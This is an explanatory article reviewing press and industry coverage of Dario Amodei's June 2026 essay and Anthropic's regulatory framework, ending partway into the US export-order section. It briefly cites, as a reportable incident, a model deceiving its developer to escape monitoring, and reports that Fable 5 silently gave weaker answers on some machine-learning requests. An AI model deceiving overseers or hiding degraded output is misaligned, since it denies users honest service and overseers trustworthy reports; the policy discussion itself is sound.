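# Press and industry reception of Dario Amodei's June 2026 call for binding AI regulation

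## What did Amodei ask governments to do in June 2026?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published on his website on 10 June 2026, he asked governments to make safety testing compulsory for frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and to take the power to block models that fail. Anthropic released two policy documents alongside the essay. The Advanced AI Framework ("the framework") develops his request into a regulatory scheme, and the other document deals with job losses. Some Chinese accounts, such as Sina's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), date the essay to 11 June, probably because of the time difference.

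In January, Amodei had published a much longer essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is easy to confuse with the June one. Kahn (2026) covered the January essay for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. According to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*, Amodei was then still asking for transparency legislation. Such laws make AI developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents but do not let the state stop a release. By June he thought they were no longer enough.

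### Why Anthropic first asked only for transparency

Amodei explains the earlier position by pointing to how little anyone knew about AI's dangers in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic already believed that future models might help someone build biological weapons, or might misbehave on their own in ways that threatened large numbers of people, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them. He argues that a law written then could easily have created pointless compliance work while missing the main sources of risk.

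He ties this to two older ideas about regulation. The first, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to decide complicated trade-offs well. The second, the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. That dilemma is also a reason not to wait. His practical example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety rules. When the company fixes a list of requirements in advance, he writes, the ones that matter little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. The 95% figure is an insider's illustration, not a measurement. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. For the same reasons, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks.

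So the company backed disclosure, expecting the reports to provide evidence for narrower laws later. Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 that September and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's attempt. SB 53 would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before deploying a powerful new model, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic and several rivals already did much of this, but the company argued that without a law, competition might tempt laboratories to cut back on these practices.

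New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same design, and Anthropic supported both. SB 315 was still a bill when the essay appeared. The state legislature had passed it on 29 May, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the other two laws, it also requires a yearly outside audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act but has no say in whether a model is safe enough to release.

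### Why Claude Mythos Preview changed the case

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at breaking software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that in a few weeks of use the company had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. Anthropic did not release the model generally, but gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical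 software, so that they could repair their systems first.

Amodei concludes that cyber risk is no longer hypothetical, because a model of this kind could help attackers disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He also takes the episode as proof that AI models now matter strategically to states. He expects biological risks, then serious risks from AI systems acting autonomously, to follow soon.

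The support for these claims is uneven. The cyber evidence is strong because the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel have patched the flaws that Anthropic described. On automated research, Amodei cites data from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in the same piece that people are still better at choosing which problems to work on, and that no AI system can yet design its own successor. The June essay offers a forecast about biological weapons, but the reasoning behind it is in the January essay.

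The rest of Amodei's case is about speed. He thinks one or two more years of the current trend would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Congress can take several years to pass a law. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right, a legislature that waits for each danger to appear will always act too late, which lets him defend the caution of 2024 and still ask for urgency in 2026.

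### Which models the rules would cover

Amodei now wants binding regulation, meaning legal duties that the state enforces, rather than voluntary commitments. His model is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He puts frontier AI in the same class as cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Under FAA-style regulation, AI systems would need testing and approval before release.

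The essay mentions only "a threshold of compute", meaning an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which rules apply. The framework gives the figures. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework (Anthropic, 2026) and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page that shares the essay's title, give the same numbers and also require both the compute and the financial condition. The article on Sina joins the two conditions with "or", which makes the proposal look much broader than it is, because the rules would then cover any company with large AI revenue, whatever the size of its models.

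Set beside the three state laws, which Latham & Watkins compare in detail, the framework is stricter on some points and looser on others.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Company size | over $500M revenue | over $500M revenue | over $500M revenue | over $500M AI revenue, or over $1B AI research spending |
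| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside review | no duty | no duty | yearly compliance audit | regular independent evaluation of risks |
| Sanctions | fines up to $1M | fines up to $1M, then $3M | fines up to $1M, then $3M | fines that grow with global revenue; possible bans on release |

Under the state laws, all developers of very large models have some duties, and those above a revenue threshold have heavier ones. Anthropic would fully exempt developers that fall below both of its financial thresholds. It expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall over time, so it wants a government agency to review the criteria every year and suggests later switching to thresholds based on what models can do. The developer obligations include no separate rules for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

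### What developers would test and report

Testing would cover four areas:

- offensive cyber operations
- biological weapons
- loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its developer's control
- automated research and development that could speed up any of the other three

Anthropic refers to California's SB 53 for the definition of "catastrophic." The state laws set the threshold at death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

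Developers would test their own models first and publish a summary of the results. They would also publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had followed it. With any release that is materially more capable in one of the four areas or has materially weaker safeguards, they would include a system card, which describes the model's tests, capabilities and limits. Every six months they would produce a risk report on their models as a whole, including any substantially riskier ones they use only internally. They would have 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the agency, such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

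Amodei also called for third-party testing, in which a body independent of the developer assesses its model. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, get access to the most capable models and say in a published review whether it disagrees with the developer's conclusions. Amodei leaves open whether a government agency should do this work, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The second arrangement is known as regulatory markets. Anthropic admits that a mature supply of such evaluators does not exist yet. It also worries that companies would pick the most lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them at random in high-stakes cases.

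### When the government could block a model

The framework would let an agency act when it finds any of four violations. Three are procedural: the developer has not completed or published the required reports, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, in the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation, of a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

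Amodei says the power needs protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic lists several ways to provide it. One is to make the agency go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders for emergencies that would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Another is to let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. An agency limited in this way could do very little if it distrusted a reassuring evaluation, unless it had done the evaluation itself. The agency should also hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited review.

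This part of the framework is much less settled than the essay suggests. Anthropic labels the reporting and evaluation duties "recommended" and the blocking power "possible approaches", which policymakers can choose from and combine, perhaps starting with a lighter version. The framework also has no step at which a finished model must wait for a certificate, as a new aircraft must. The evaluator reviews the developer's most recent risk report, and the agency steps in after a violation. A legislature that wanted to require approval before release would have to add that requirement itself.

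Amodei thinks stronger measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but he does not want to legislate for that yet. He welcomed President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary government review of new models, as a small step in the right direction.

Anthropic also said Congress should not preempt, or override, state laws unless it passes a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and even then only for the specific functions that the federal law takes over. States would keep their authority over matters such as child safety and consumer protection. But the framework counts closely related reporting duties among the functions Congress might take over, so a federal law that copied its 15-day deadline could displace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

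### The other policy areas and the $350 million

Regulation takes up one of the essay's five sections. On the economy, Amodei proposes better tracking of job losses, incentives to keep people in work and, if the losses prove large and permanent, income support funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. On science, he wants drug regulators to prepare for a large increase in AI-designed medicines and to accept AI-based evidence once it works. On civil liberties, he calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an end to the government's bulk purchase of personal data. In the last section, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries.

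The $350 million that appeared in many headlines, a total also given on Anthropic's *Policy* page, is for the economic proposals. None of it is for testing AI models. According to the economic half of Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pages, $200 million will go to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for trials and evaluations of public policies, and $150 million will go to a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers. The Sina article attaches the pledge to both proposals, an easy mistake to make because a sentence in Amodei's essay is loosely worded. Fortune (2026) found few details about the research fund on the day of the announcement. Anthropic later said the fund would support outside research on the interventions in its economic framework and on other open questions.

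### The ten days before the essay

The essay followed several announcements by Anthropic that month. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) said it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. On 4 June, according to Scientific American, the company published "When AI Builds Itself", in which it said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described as coming from a significantly more powerful tier of models. Amodei's essay, which asked for a power to block such releases, appeared on 10 June. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive that, by Anthropic's account,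 suspended all access to Fable 5.

A company that proposes rules for its own industry while preparing to sell shares invites suspicion of regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm shapes the rules to serve itself rather than the public. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Rilinger (2026), in *Regulatory capture*, separates material capture, which works through bribes or jobs that pass between agency and industry, from cognitive capture, in which an industry shapes how regulators see the problem. Publishing a draft scheme is nothing like bribery, but it could contribute to cognitive capture if officials came to rely on Anthropic's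 description of the risks and of which companies pose them. The same document could also inform officials well, and we can't tell from the timing alone which effect it would have.

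## How did American and European outlets report the essay?

The first American reports focused mainly on the essay's call for a new government power to block dangerous AI models. This was a reasonable lead, because Amodei puts regulation first among his five policy areas and the blocking power was the biggest change from Anthropic's earlier support for transparency legislation. But as a result, many readers learned little about the other four areas.

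### Axios and Bloomberg

Axios published *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* on the day of the essay. Its opening sentence is slightly more careful than the headline, reporting that Amodei wants the government to be legally able to block or deter such systems. The essay supports both versions, since Amodei writes that the release of unsafe frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" and, a few lines later, asks for the government to have the power to do so.

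Axios reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. That fits President Trump's recent executive order, which stopped short of requiring developers to seek approval, as Fiegerman (2026) reported for Bloomberg the same day in *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*. Both reports contrast the essay with the order, and neither mentions that Amodei thanked the administration for issuing it.

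Axios also predicted a new round of accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. It quoted no critics and named nobody who had said this about the essay. It also didn't mention that Anthropic had filed a draft registration for a share sale nine days earlier, which would have helped readers judge the accusations.

Axios covered the essay's other subjects better than Bloomberg did. It listed wage insurance, tax incentives and capital accounts for workers, the ban on domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and faster approval of drugs discovered with AI. The last item shows that Amodei does not want stricter regulation everywhere. For products that AI helps to develop, such as medicines, he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about them missing risks.

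Fiegerman covered only the regulation of AI models, so he presented the essay as purely a safety proposal. He gave some background that Axios lacked, including Anthropic's call the week before for governments and developers to decide together when to slow work on AI. But he wrote that "AI models" should undergo mandatory testing, without mentioning the compute threshold, and he named only two of the four risk areas.

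His most serious omission is civil liberties. Amodei wants the state to be able to stop his industry's products, but later in the essay he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI. A reader who sees only the first point could easily think Amodei has great confidence in government.

The Miami Herald (2026) reprinted Bloomberg's article through Tribune Content Agency, so some of the apparent agreement among American newspapers comes from a single reporter's work.

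### How reporters used the aircraft comparison

Reporters used Amodei's comparison with aviation to explain the proposal, and some took it further than Anthropic's framework does. Wheatley (2026) opened his report for the technology site SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems*, with the example of the government grounding unsafe aeroplanes. He wrote that any model above the compute threshold would automatically face an independent investigation before its public launch. The Decoder similarly wrote that models should pass technical inspections before release.

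Amodei's wording is partly responsible for this reading, because he presents the FAA as the model and refers near the end of the essay to "pre-release testing". Anthropic's framework has no such checkpoint, so these reports describe a stricter system than the one the company drafted.

Sellers made the broadest claim, in *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Writing for the insurance trade, he warned of uncomfortable implications for every insurer, broker and underwriter adopting AI. His headline covers all AI, but the proposed duties would fall only on large developers of the most powerful models. An insurer that used a chatbot to sort claims would not have to test anything. The story still had some relevance for his readers, because an insurer could lose access to a model that the government blocked.

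Wheatley made two other mistakes. He wrote that Amodei never uses the word "voluntary", but it appears twice in a footnote about Anthropic's own safety policies. This hardly matters, since Amodei does want compliance rather than cooperation. More seriously, Wheatley claimed that independent auditors would get an effective veto. In the essay, the government decides after considering the auditors' assessment, as Wheatley himself had written earlier in the article.

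Shorter reports were sometimes more careful. *Anthropic boss calls for government power to halt risky AI systems* (2026), from the English service of the German news agency DPA, referred in its first sentence to "powerful models" and risk-based oversight. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* named the company rather than its chief executive in its headline. Unlike Axios and Bloomberg, it reported the restriction to four listed risks and the protections against political favouritism. Without those limits, a power to block AI sounds like general state control over software. Tech Newsday also mentioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to sell shares later in the year.

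### The ABC interview

Amodei stressed the limits himself in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), which drew on an interview with Linsey Davis published that evening. He told her the government should be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way". They then discussed jobs, a possible pause in AI development, and China.

Much of what Amodei told ABC goes beyond the essay. The essay suggests "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and Amodei added corporate tax in general. The essay does not propose a pause, but he told ABC that all the relevant developers and countries, including adversaries, would have to agree to one, that others would need to be able to verify it, and that they should at least try. He also said that he did not trust China at all, and that if China had built Mythos it would have used the model to attack the United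 States. The essay names China once, in a sentence about chip exports, so someone who knew it only through ABC would probably expect it to be much angrier than it is.

ABC News also described Mythos as a model developed to discover software vulnerabilities, but it was a general-purpose model. The difference affects the argument for regulation, because if only purpose-built hacking tools were dangerous, a government could restrict those tools and leave other models alone. Amodei wants tests for every model above the threshold because dangerous abilities can appear in systems not designed for attack.

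### The Decoder's Cold War reading

The Decoder, a German site that publishes in English, instead used its headline to call the essay a Cold War playbook for the AI age. But most of the article summarizes the two policy frameworks, and the Cold War argument comes in the last section. There the site points out that Amodei puts AI in the same class as nuclear weapons and compares a country with powerful AI facing one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. It describes his coalition as like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

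The text supports this well. Amodei wants the coalition to deny chips to adversaries, organise mutual defence, and "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. Containment was the name of America's policy towards the Soviet Union.

But The Decoder left out how the coalition is supposed to grow, which makes the plan sound less open than it is. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less naturally aligned countries that met its standards, and Amodei writes that ideally the whole world would join. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, though, which would keep out the governments he is most worried about unless they changed how they rule. The Cold War label is a fair description of how the coalition would begin, but less so of the worldwide membership he hopes for.

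The article places his "fully automated drone army" next to the Marines and swordsmen, as if both belonged to a war between countries. The essay describes the drone army as a domestic danger, because drones might carry out an unlawful order that soldiers may refuse.

The Decoder also gave the fullest account of the economic plan, which ties its measures to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, Anthropic proposes wage insurance and capital accounts from birth. At around 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance, and above historic highs it would consider a universal basic income or public wealth funds. None of the reports compared here made the plan their main story, although the $350 million pledge made headlines elsewhere.

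| | Axios | Fiegerman | The Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline subject | blocking dangerous AI | blocking new models | Cold War thinking |
| Jobs | several proposals | not covered | three-stage plan |
| Drug approval | brief | not covered | brief |
| Civil liberties | autonomous weapons | not covered | weapons and surveillance data |
| Coalition of democracies | half a sentence | not covered | main interpretive point |
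| Anthropic's planned share sale | not mentioned | not mentioned | mentioned at the end |
| Outside critic quoted | none | none | none |

### A French translation with critical notes

Two searches in German and one in Spanish found no first-week reports, and a search for Guardian and BBC coverage also found none. These searches are too few to show that those newsrooms ignored the essay.

On 12 June, the French journal Le Grand Continent published a translation with commentary. Storchan (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle pose un problème exponentiel à l'humanité*, presents the essay as the last part of a trilogy. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) described the benefits of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* described the dangers, and the June essay prescribes what to do. His introduction counts macroeconomics and tax as separate policy areas but omits regulation, which American reporters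 had treated as the news, although the translation and notes cover it.

The French translation changes some of the meaning. Amodei wants a power to "block or deter" deployment, but the French has "bloquer ou empêcher" (block or prevent), which loses the suggestion that penalties might be enough. "Regulatory markets", Amodei's option of using private evaluators, becomes "marchés réglementés" (regulated markets). Amodei's guess that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind" becomes a firmer statement that such risks will soon multiply.

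Storchan makes criticisms that the first American reports lacked. Beside the passage on Mythos, he argues that no developer keeps a lead for long. He cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that simulated a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. He also suspects that a shortage of computing power kept Mythos from general release at least as much as safety concerns did. His evidence for this is weak because it is a remark Anthropic made about capacity for Fable 5, a later model.

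His sharpest note, on Amodei's defence of transparency, concerns Fable 5, which Anthropic had released with a hidden safeguard that gave worse answers to some advanced machine-learning requests without telling the user. After researchers complained, Anthropic admitted on 11 June that it had made the wrong trade-off and said it would notify users in future. The case for testing models does not depend on this episode, but the episode does bear on how far to trust a developer's own account of its models, which is one reason Amodei gives outside evaluators a role.

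## How did Japanese, Chinese and other Asian outlets present it?

Some Asian publications focused on why a company would want the government to regulate it, a question most of the first American reports did not address. Other Asian publications only summarised or translated the essay.

### A "heterodox" proposal in Japan

On 15 June Cloud Watch (クラウド Watch), a Japanese business-technology site owned by the publisher Impress, ran a column on the essay in its weekly series about technology overseas. The column's headline, *AIを作った者が自らへの縛りを求める Anthropic CEOの異端の提言* (2026), translates roughly as "A maker of AI seeks constraints on himself: the heterodox proposal of Anthropic's CEO".

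The Japanese word translated here as "heterodox", 異端 (*itan*), can mean religious heresy, but it also describes anyone who departs from a group's accepted view. An 異端児 (*itanji*) is a maverick, sometimes an admired one, so "heretical" is a possible translation but probably too harsh. The accepted view in this case is presumably that of AI companies, which usually want fewer rules. Cloud Watch's summary line mentioned only the call for "FAA-type safety regulation", the part of the essay that Axios and Bloomberg had also led with.

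Amodei was less of a heretic than the headline suggests. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that an agency should license powerful AI models and be able to revoke the licences. Amodei wrote in June that other AI companies were coming round to positions Anthropic had held for years.

The headline also mentions only constraints on Amodei himself, which makes him sound conscientious. But the rules would bind Anthropic's large competitors too, and much of the argument over the essay is about whether he is acting out of conscience or looking for an advantage over them.

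Other Japanese analysis soon moved on to the export order. In *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか*, written for the Daiwa Institute of Research, 新田 and 田邉 (2026) asked why the US government had stopped Anthropic's newest models.

### Early summaries in China, South Korea and Malaysia

Sina, a large Chinese news portal, had a summary online by 7:39 a.m. on 11 June. Unlike Bloomberg, Sina covered all five policy areas. It also included a proposal that few other outlets mentioned, which would give people in legal proceedings a right to AI systems as capable as those the government uses.

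The summary has two mistakes that make the situation sound worse than Amodei described it. It says that a series of cybersecurity incidents triggered by Claude Mythos Preview prompted the proposal, but Anthropic had reported flaws that the model found, not a series of attacks. It also says that Amodei considers the risks of AI comparable to those of aviation or nuclear technology, but he treats nuclear-style rules only as a possibility for later.

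South Korea's DigitalToday made that distinction in its report of the same day. It also explained the change from transparency legislation to binding regulation more clearly than most early reports, but it dated Anthropic's support for all three state laws to 2025, when the Illinois bill belongs to 2026. It left out civil liberties and the coalition of democracies. The second omission is surprising because the coalition's plans centre on chips, and two of the world's largest memory chip makers are South Korean.

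In Malaysia, the news platform Newswav carried the report by the German news agency DPA, which gave the essay more Asian readers, though the reporting was European.

None of these three reports quoted a critic or suggested a motive beyond the reasons Amodei gave. They show what people in the region could read about the essay on the first day, but little about what anyone there thought of it.

### Xinzhiyuan and the end of self-regulation

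Xinzhiyuan (新智元), a Chinese publication that covers AI, had much stronger opinions. Its article ran under a headline announcing that the era of AI self-regulation was over. Sina carried the article on 23 June with an introduction by the reposter. Xinzhiyuan called the essay a 檄文 (*xíwén*), the kind of proclamation that Chinese generals and rebels once issued to rally people against an enemy.

Xinzhiyuan presented Amodei's request as a rare step for the head of a leading AI laboratory and a complete break with Silicon Valley's unspoken agreement to resist regulation. The claim of a complete break is overstated for the same reason "heterodox" is. But Xinzhiyuan did tell readers that Amodei wanted strict rules for his peers as well as himself.

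Xinzhiyuan also wrote that large AI models need a spell like the one in *Journey to the West*, a novel familiar to Chinese readers. In it, the Monkey King wears a golden band around his head, and his master can recite a spell that tightens it whenever he misbehaves. The comparison suits the blocking power, which would leave developers free until something went wrong. It fits Amodei less well, because he is asking for regulation, while the Monkey King puts the band on only because his master tricks him.

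Xinzhiyuan attributed the request to fear, or at least a sudden urgency, prompted by Mythos. This is Amodei's own account, and Xinzhiyuan did not test it against any other. It cited the $350 million as evidence that Anthropic was serious, although none of that money is for safety testing. According to one section heading, Anthropic will give money to the unemployed, but the text below it correctly lists research and scholarships.

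The headline was also premature, because President Trump's review of new models was still voluntary. The reposter's introduction is even odder, because it presents the power to halt a model as Amodei's request without mentioning that eleven days earlier the US government had issued the export order that led Anthropic to suspend two models.

Xinzhiyuan's article covers Amodei's reply to people in Silicon Valley who blame the public's fear of AI on poor marketing. He answers that people are worried because the risks are real, and that their worry is a sign of democratic oversight working. Nobody in the article doubts his motives, and it does not mention Anthropic's planned share sale. It presents him as both frightened and honest, and gives the reader little reason to consider whether he might also be calculating.

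### TMTPost and the transfer of power

The Chinese technology publication TMTPost began with the same reply but was far more suspicious of the proposals. 钛媒体's *Anthropic 万字 AI 治理长文* (2026), published on Sina on 17 June, combines a commentary with a Chinese translation of the essay. The commentary describes Amodei as an executive with a strong sense of responsibility, but says that while asking for shackles on his industry, he is "objectively" trying to bring about an unprecedented transfer of power.

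The word "objectively" (客观上) normally distinguishes an action's effect from its intent, but the writer blurs that distinction by adding that Amodei is trying to bring about the transfer. The writer is clearer elsewhere, saying that Amodei's starting point is "undoubtedly" human safety and that the leaders of the big AI companies are not wicked schemers. In the writer's account, the technology has grown so large that it leaves a power vacuum, and the companies drift into filling it.

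The commentary gives three examples of how this might happen. The first is the cost of compliance. The writer argues that this cost made aviation an oligopoly, and that FAA-style regulation would do the same to AI because start-ups and open-source projects could not afford review fees, regular attacks by hired testers and other security checks. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) had made much the same argument two days earlier.

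This argument mostly misdescribes the framework. Anthropic wants regular security testing only for developers above both its compute and its financial thresholds, so a start-up with little money would be exempt. The argument is stronger for a fast-growing company about to cross those thresholds, or if the government later lowers them. The comparison with aviation is also incomplete, because designing an airliner would cost billions even without certification.

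The second example is medicine. Amodei wants drug regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some slow trials, and the writer thinks this would let AI companies overrun the pharmaceutical industry. Faster approval would help AI companies if they developed drugs or sold models to those who do, but it would also help established drug companies and patients, so the benefit to AI companies is a weak argument against it.

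The third example is the coalition of democracies. The writer asks who would supply the technology, who would be shut out and who would profit. These are fair questions to ask a company that sells the technology.

TMTPost likened today's AI companies to the East India Company, a comparison it credits to Amodei. The company began as a spice trader, then raised armies, set up courts and issued money to protect its routes and growing interests, until it ruled much of India. The writer thinks AI companies are on the same path, with computing power in place of gunboats, because they already write their own safety standards, test their own models and draw up plans for international alliances.

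Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and a government agency would weaken the first two of those habits. He also wants AI companies to have more separation of powers and accountability than private firms usually do, a point quoted in Fudan's 15 June commentary but missing from TMTPost's. The comparison is more convincing on the third habit. Anthropic wrote the draft law and Amodei sketched the alliance, and a company can gain influence by being the first to give officials a detailed plan, even without an army.

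The commentary ends by turning from power to ordinary people. If AI takes over most mental work, the writer says, a basic income would keep people fed but would not give them a purpose. The writer answers with Amodei's point that people still devote their lives to chess and Go, long after machines became better at both.

### How Chinese readers learned about the coalition

Chinese readers got very different accounts of the coalition. It is the part of the essay that concerns China most directly, because it would cut the country off from advanced chips.

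The early summary on Sina said bluntly that democracies should form an exclusive alliance, jointly control the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their defence, and share the economic and scientific gains only with allies. Like The Decoder, it left out Amodei's hope that other countries would eventually join.

Xinzhiyuan's article on Sina does not mention the coalition. One of its headings mentions science and rights, but the text below covers only science. The article, the most admiring of these Chinese pieces, therefore omits the passages its readers were most likely to resent.

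TMTPost's commentary described an arrangement among "developed countries" (发达国家), whereas Amodei had written about democracies. The new wording changes who could join, since India is a democracy but few people would call it a developed country. It also removes Amodei's central condition that members must reject the use of AI for repression.

TMTPost's editors prefaced the translation with a warning that an American executive had written the proposals from a Western point of view. They said that the plans for an alliance and chip controls were somewhat protectionist, and that the international mainstream favoured cooperation among equal sovereign states under the United Nations. The Chinese government takes the same position on the UN. The warning is a real criticism, but it may also have made the text easier to publish in China.

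The translation keeps the "may" that the French version dropped from Amodei's guess about autonomy risks. The translators explained his English idioms in brackets, including "coming down the pike". A reader who skipped the commentary would have got a fairly accurate idea of his case for regulation from the translation.

### Fudan on the slowdown call and the share sale

The most detailed commercial explanation came from researchers at Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, published on 17 June 2026, is about Anthropic's 4 June report, "When AI Builds Itself", rather than the June essay, but the question about motives is the same.

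The researchers first note that Anthropic published its call for an option to pause three days after filing for its share sale, and that it had filed a week after raising $65 billion. They argue that safety is the company's main way of standing out from competitors and an important reason for its high valuation, so a dramatic safety announcement just before a share sale would make commercial sense.

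They also point out that the evidence of danger doubles as advertising. Anthropic wrote that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, and that Mythos Preview had sped up some code 52-fold. These numbers might alarm a regulator but would probably impress an investor. The point is good, but it applies to any company that publishes evidence about a powerful model, and hiding the evidence would be worse.

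Their third argument is that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called for a pause of at least six months. They contrast this with his support for a pause now that Anthropic is worth almost a trillion dollars. But the letter asked laboratories to stop training more powerful models immediately, while Anthropic asked for the world to have the option of stopping.

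Fudan University's researchers overlook this difference more than once. They quote Anthropic's sentence about an option, but also write that the company urged its competitors to halt, and they treat the release of Fable 5 on 9 June as inconsistent with that call. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had told the BBC that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. A company can want the industry to have a brake and still release models without contradicting itself, although the speed of its releases may make other people doubt how worried its leaders are.

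Their stronger evidence concerns national security. They cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Offensive cyber capability is one of the four dangers the company wants governments to test for. Anthropic could reply that it trusts a democratic government with abilities it would keep from criminals, but that is a claim about who should hold power, and calling it "safety" hides the disagreement.

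Much of this case comes from the American debate. The researchers quote David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, and Sam Altman, who called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". They also cite Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who wondered whether Anthropic wanted to slow its competitors down. They quote no Chinese company or official. Their commentary is an independent judgement, but it isn't separate Chinese confirmation of what American critics were saying.

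### Conscience, fear, strategy or power

The dates don't show which explanation is right. Mythos appeared in April and the share filing in early June, so either fear or calculation could have led Amodei to publish the essay on 10 June.

Decisions that cost Anthropic money are better evidence of its motives. The company refused to let the US Department of Defense drop two contract terms that ban using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company said would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. This looks like conscience, or at least a principle the company was willing to lose money for. Fudan University's researchers instead see the dispute as part of Anthropic's brand-building. They may be right that it helped the company's image. But if both profitable and expensive decisions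 count as marketing, it is hard to imagine what Anthropic could do that would count against the theory.

TMTPost is vague about how a testing law would turn a company into something like a state, but its explanation does not depend on Amodei's motives. Whether he was sincere or seeking profit, his rules could prevent a disaster or leave a few companies with too much influence. Judging the law requires looking at its terms, but most of these articles devoted more space to Amodei.

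## How did the US export order two days later change the coverage?

On 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. After the order, most reporters stopped asking whether Amodei's proposed law was a good idea. They wrote about why the government had acted, whether other countries could still rely on American AI, and whether Anthropic had brought the order on itself.

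### From the release to the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Amodei published his essay on 10 June.

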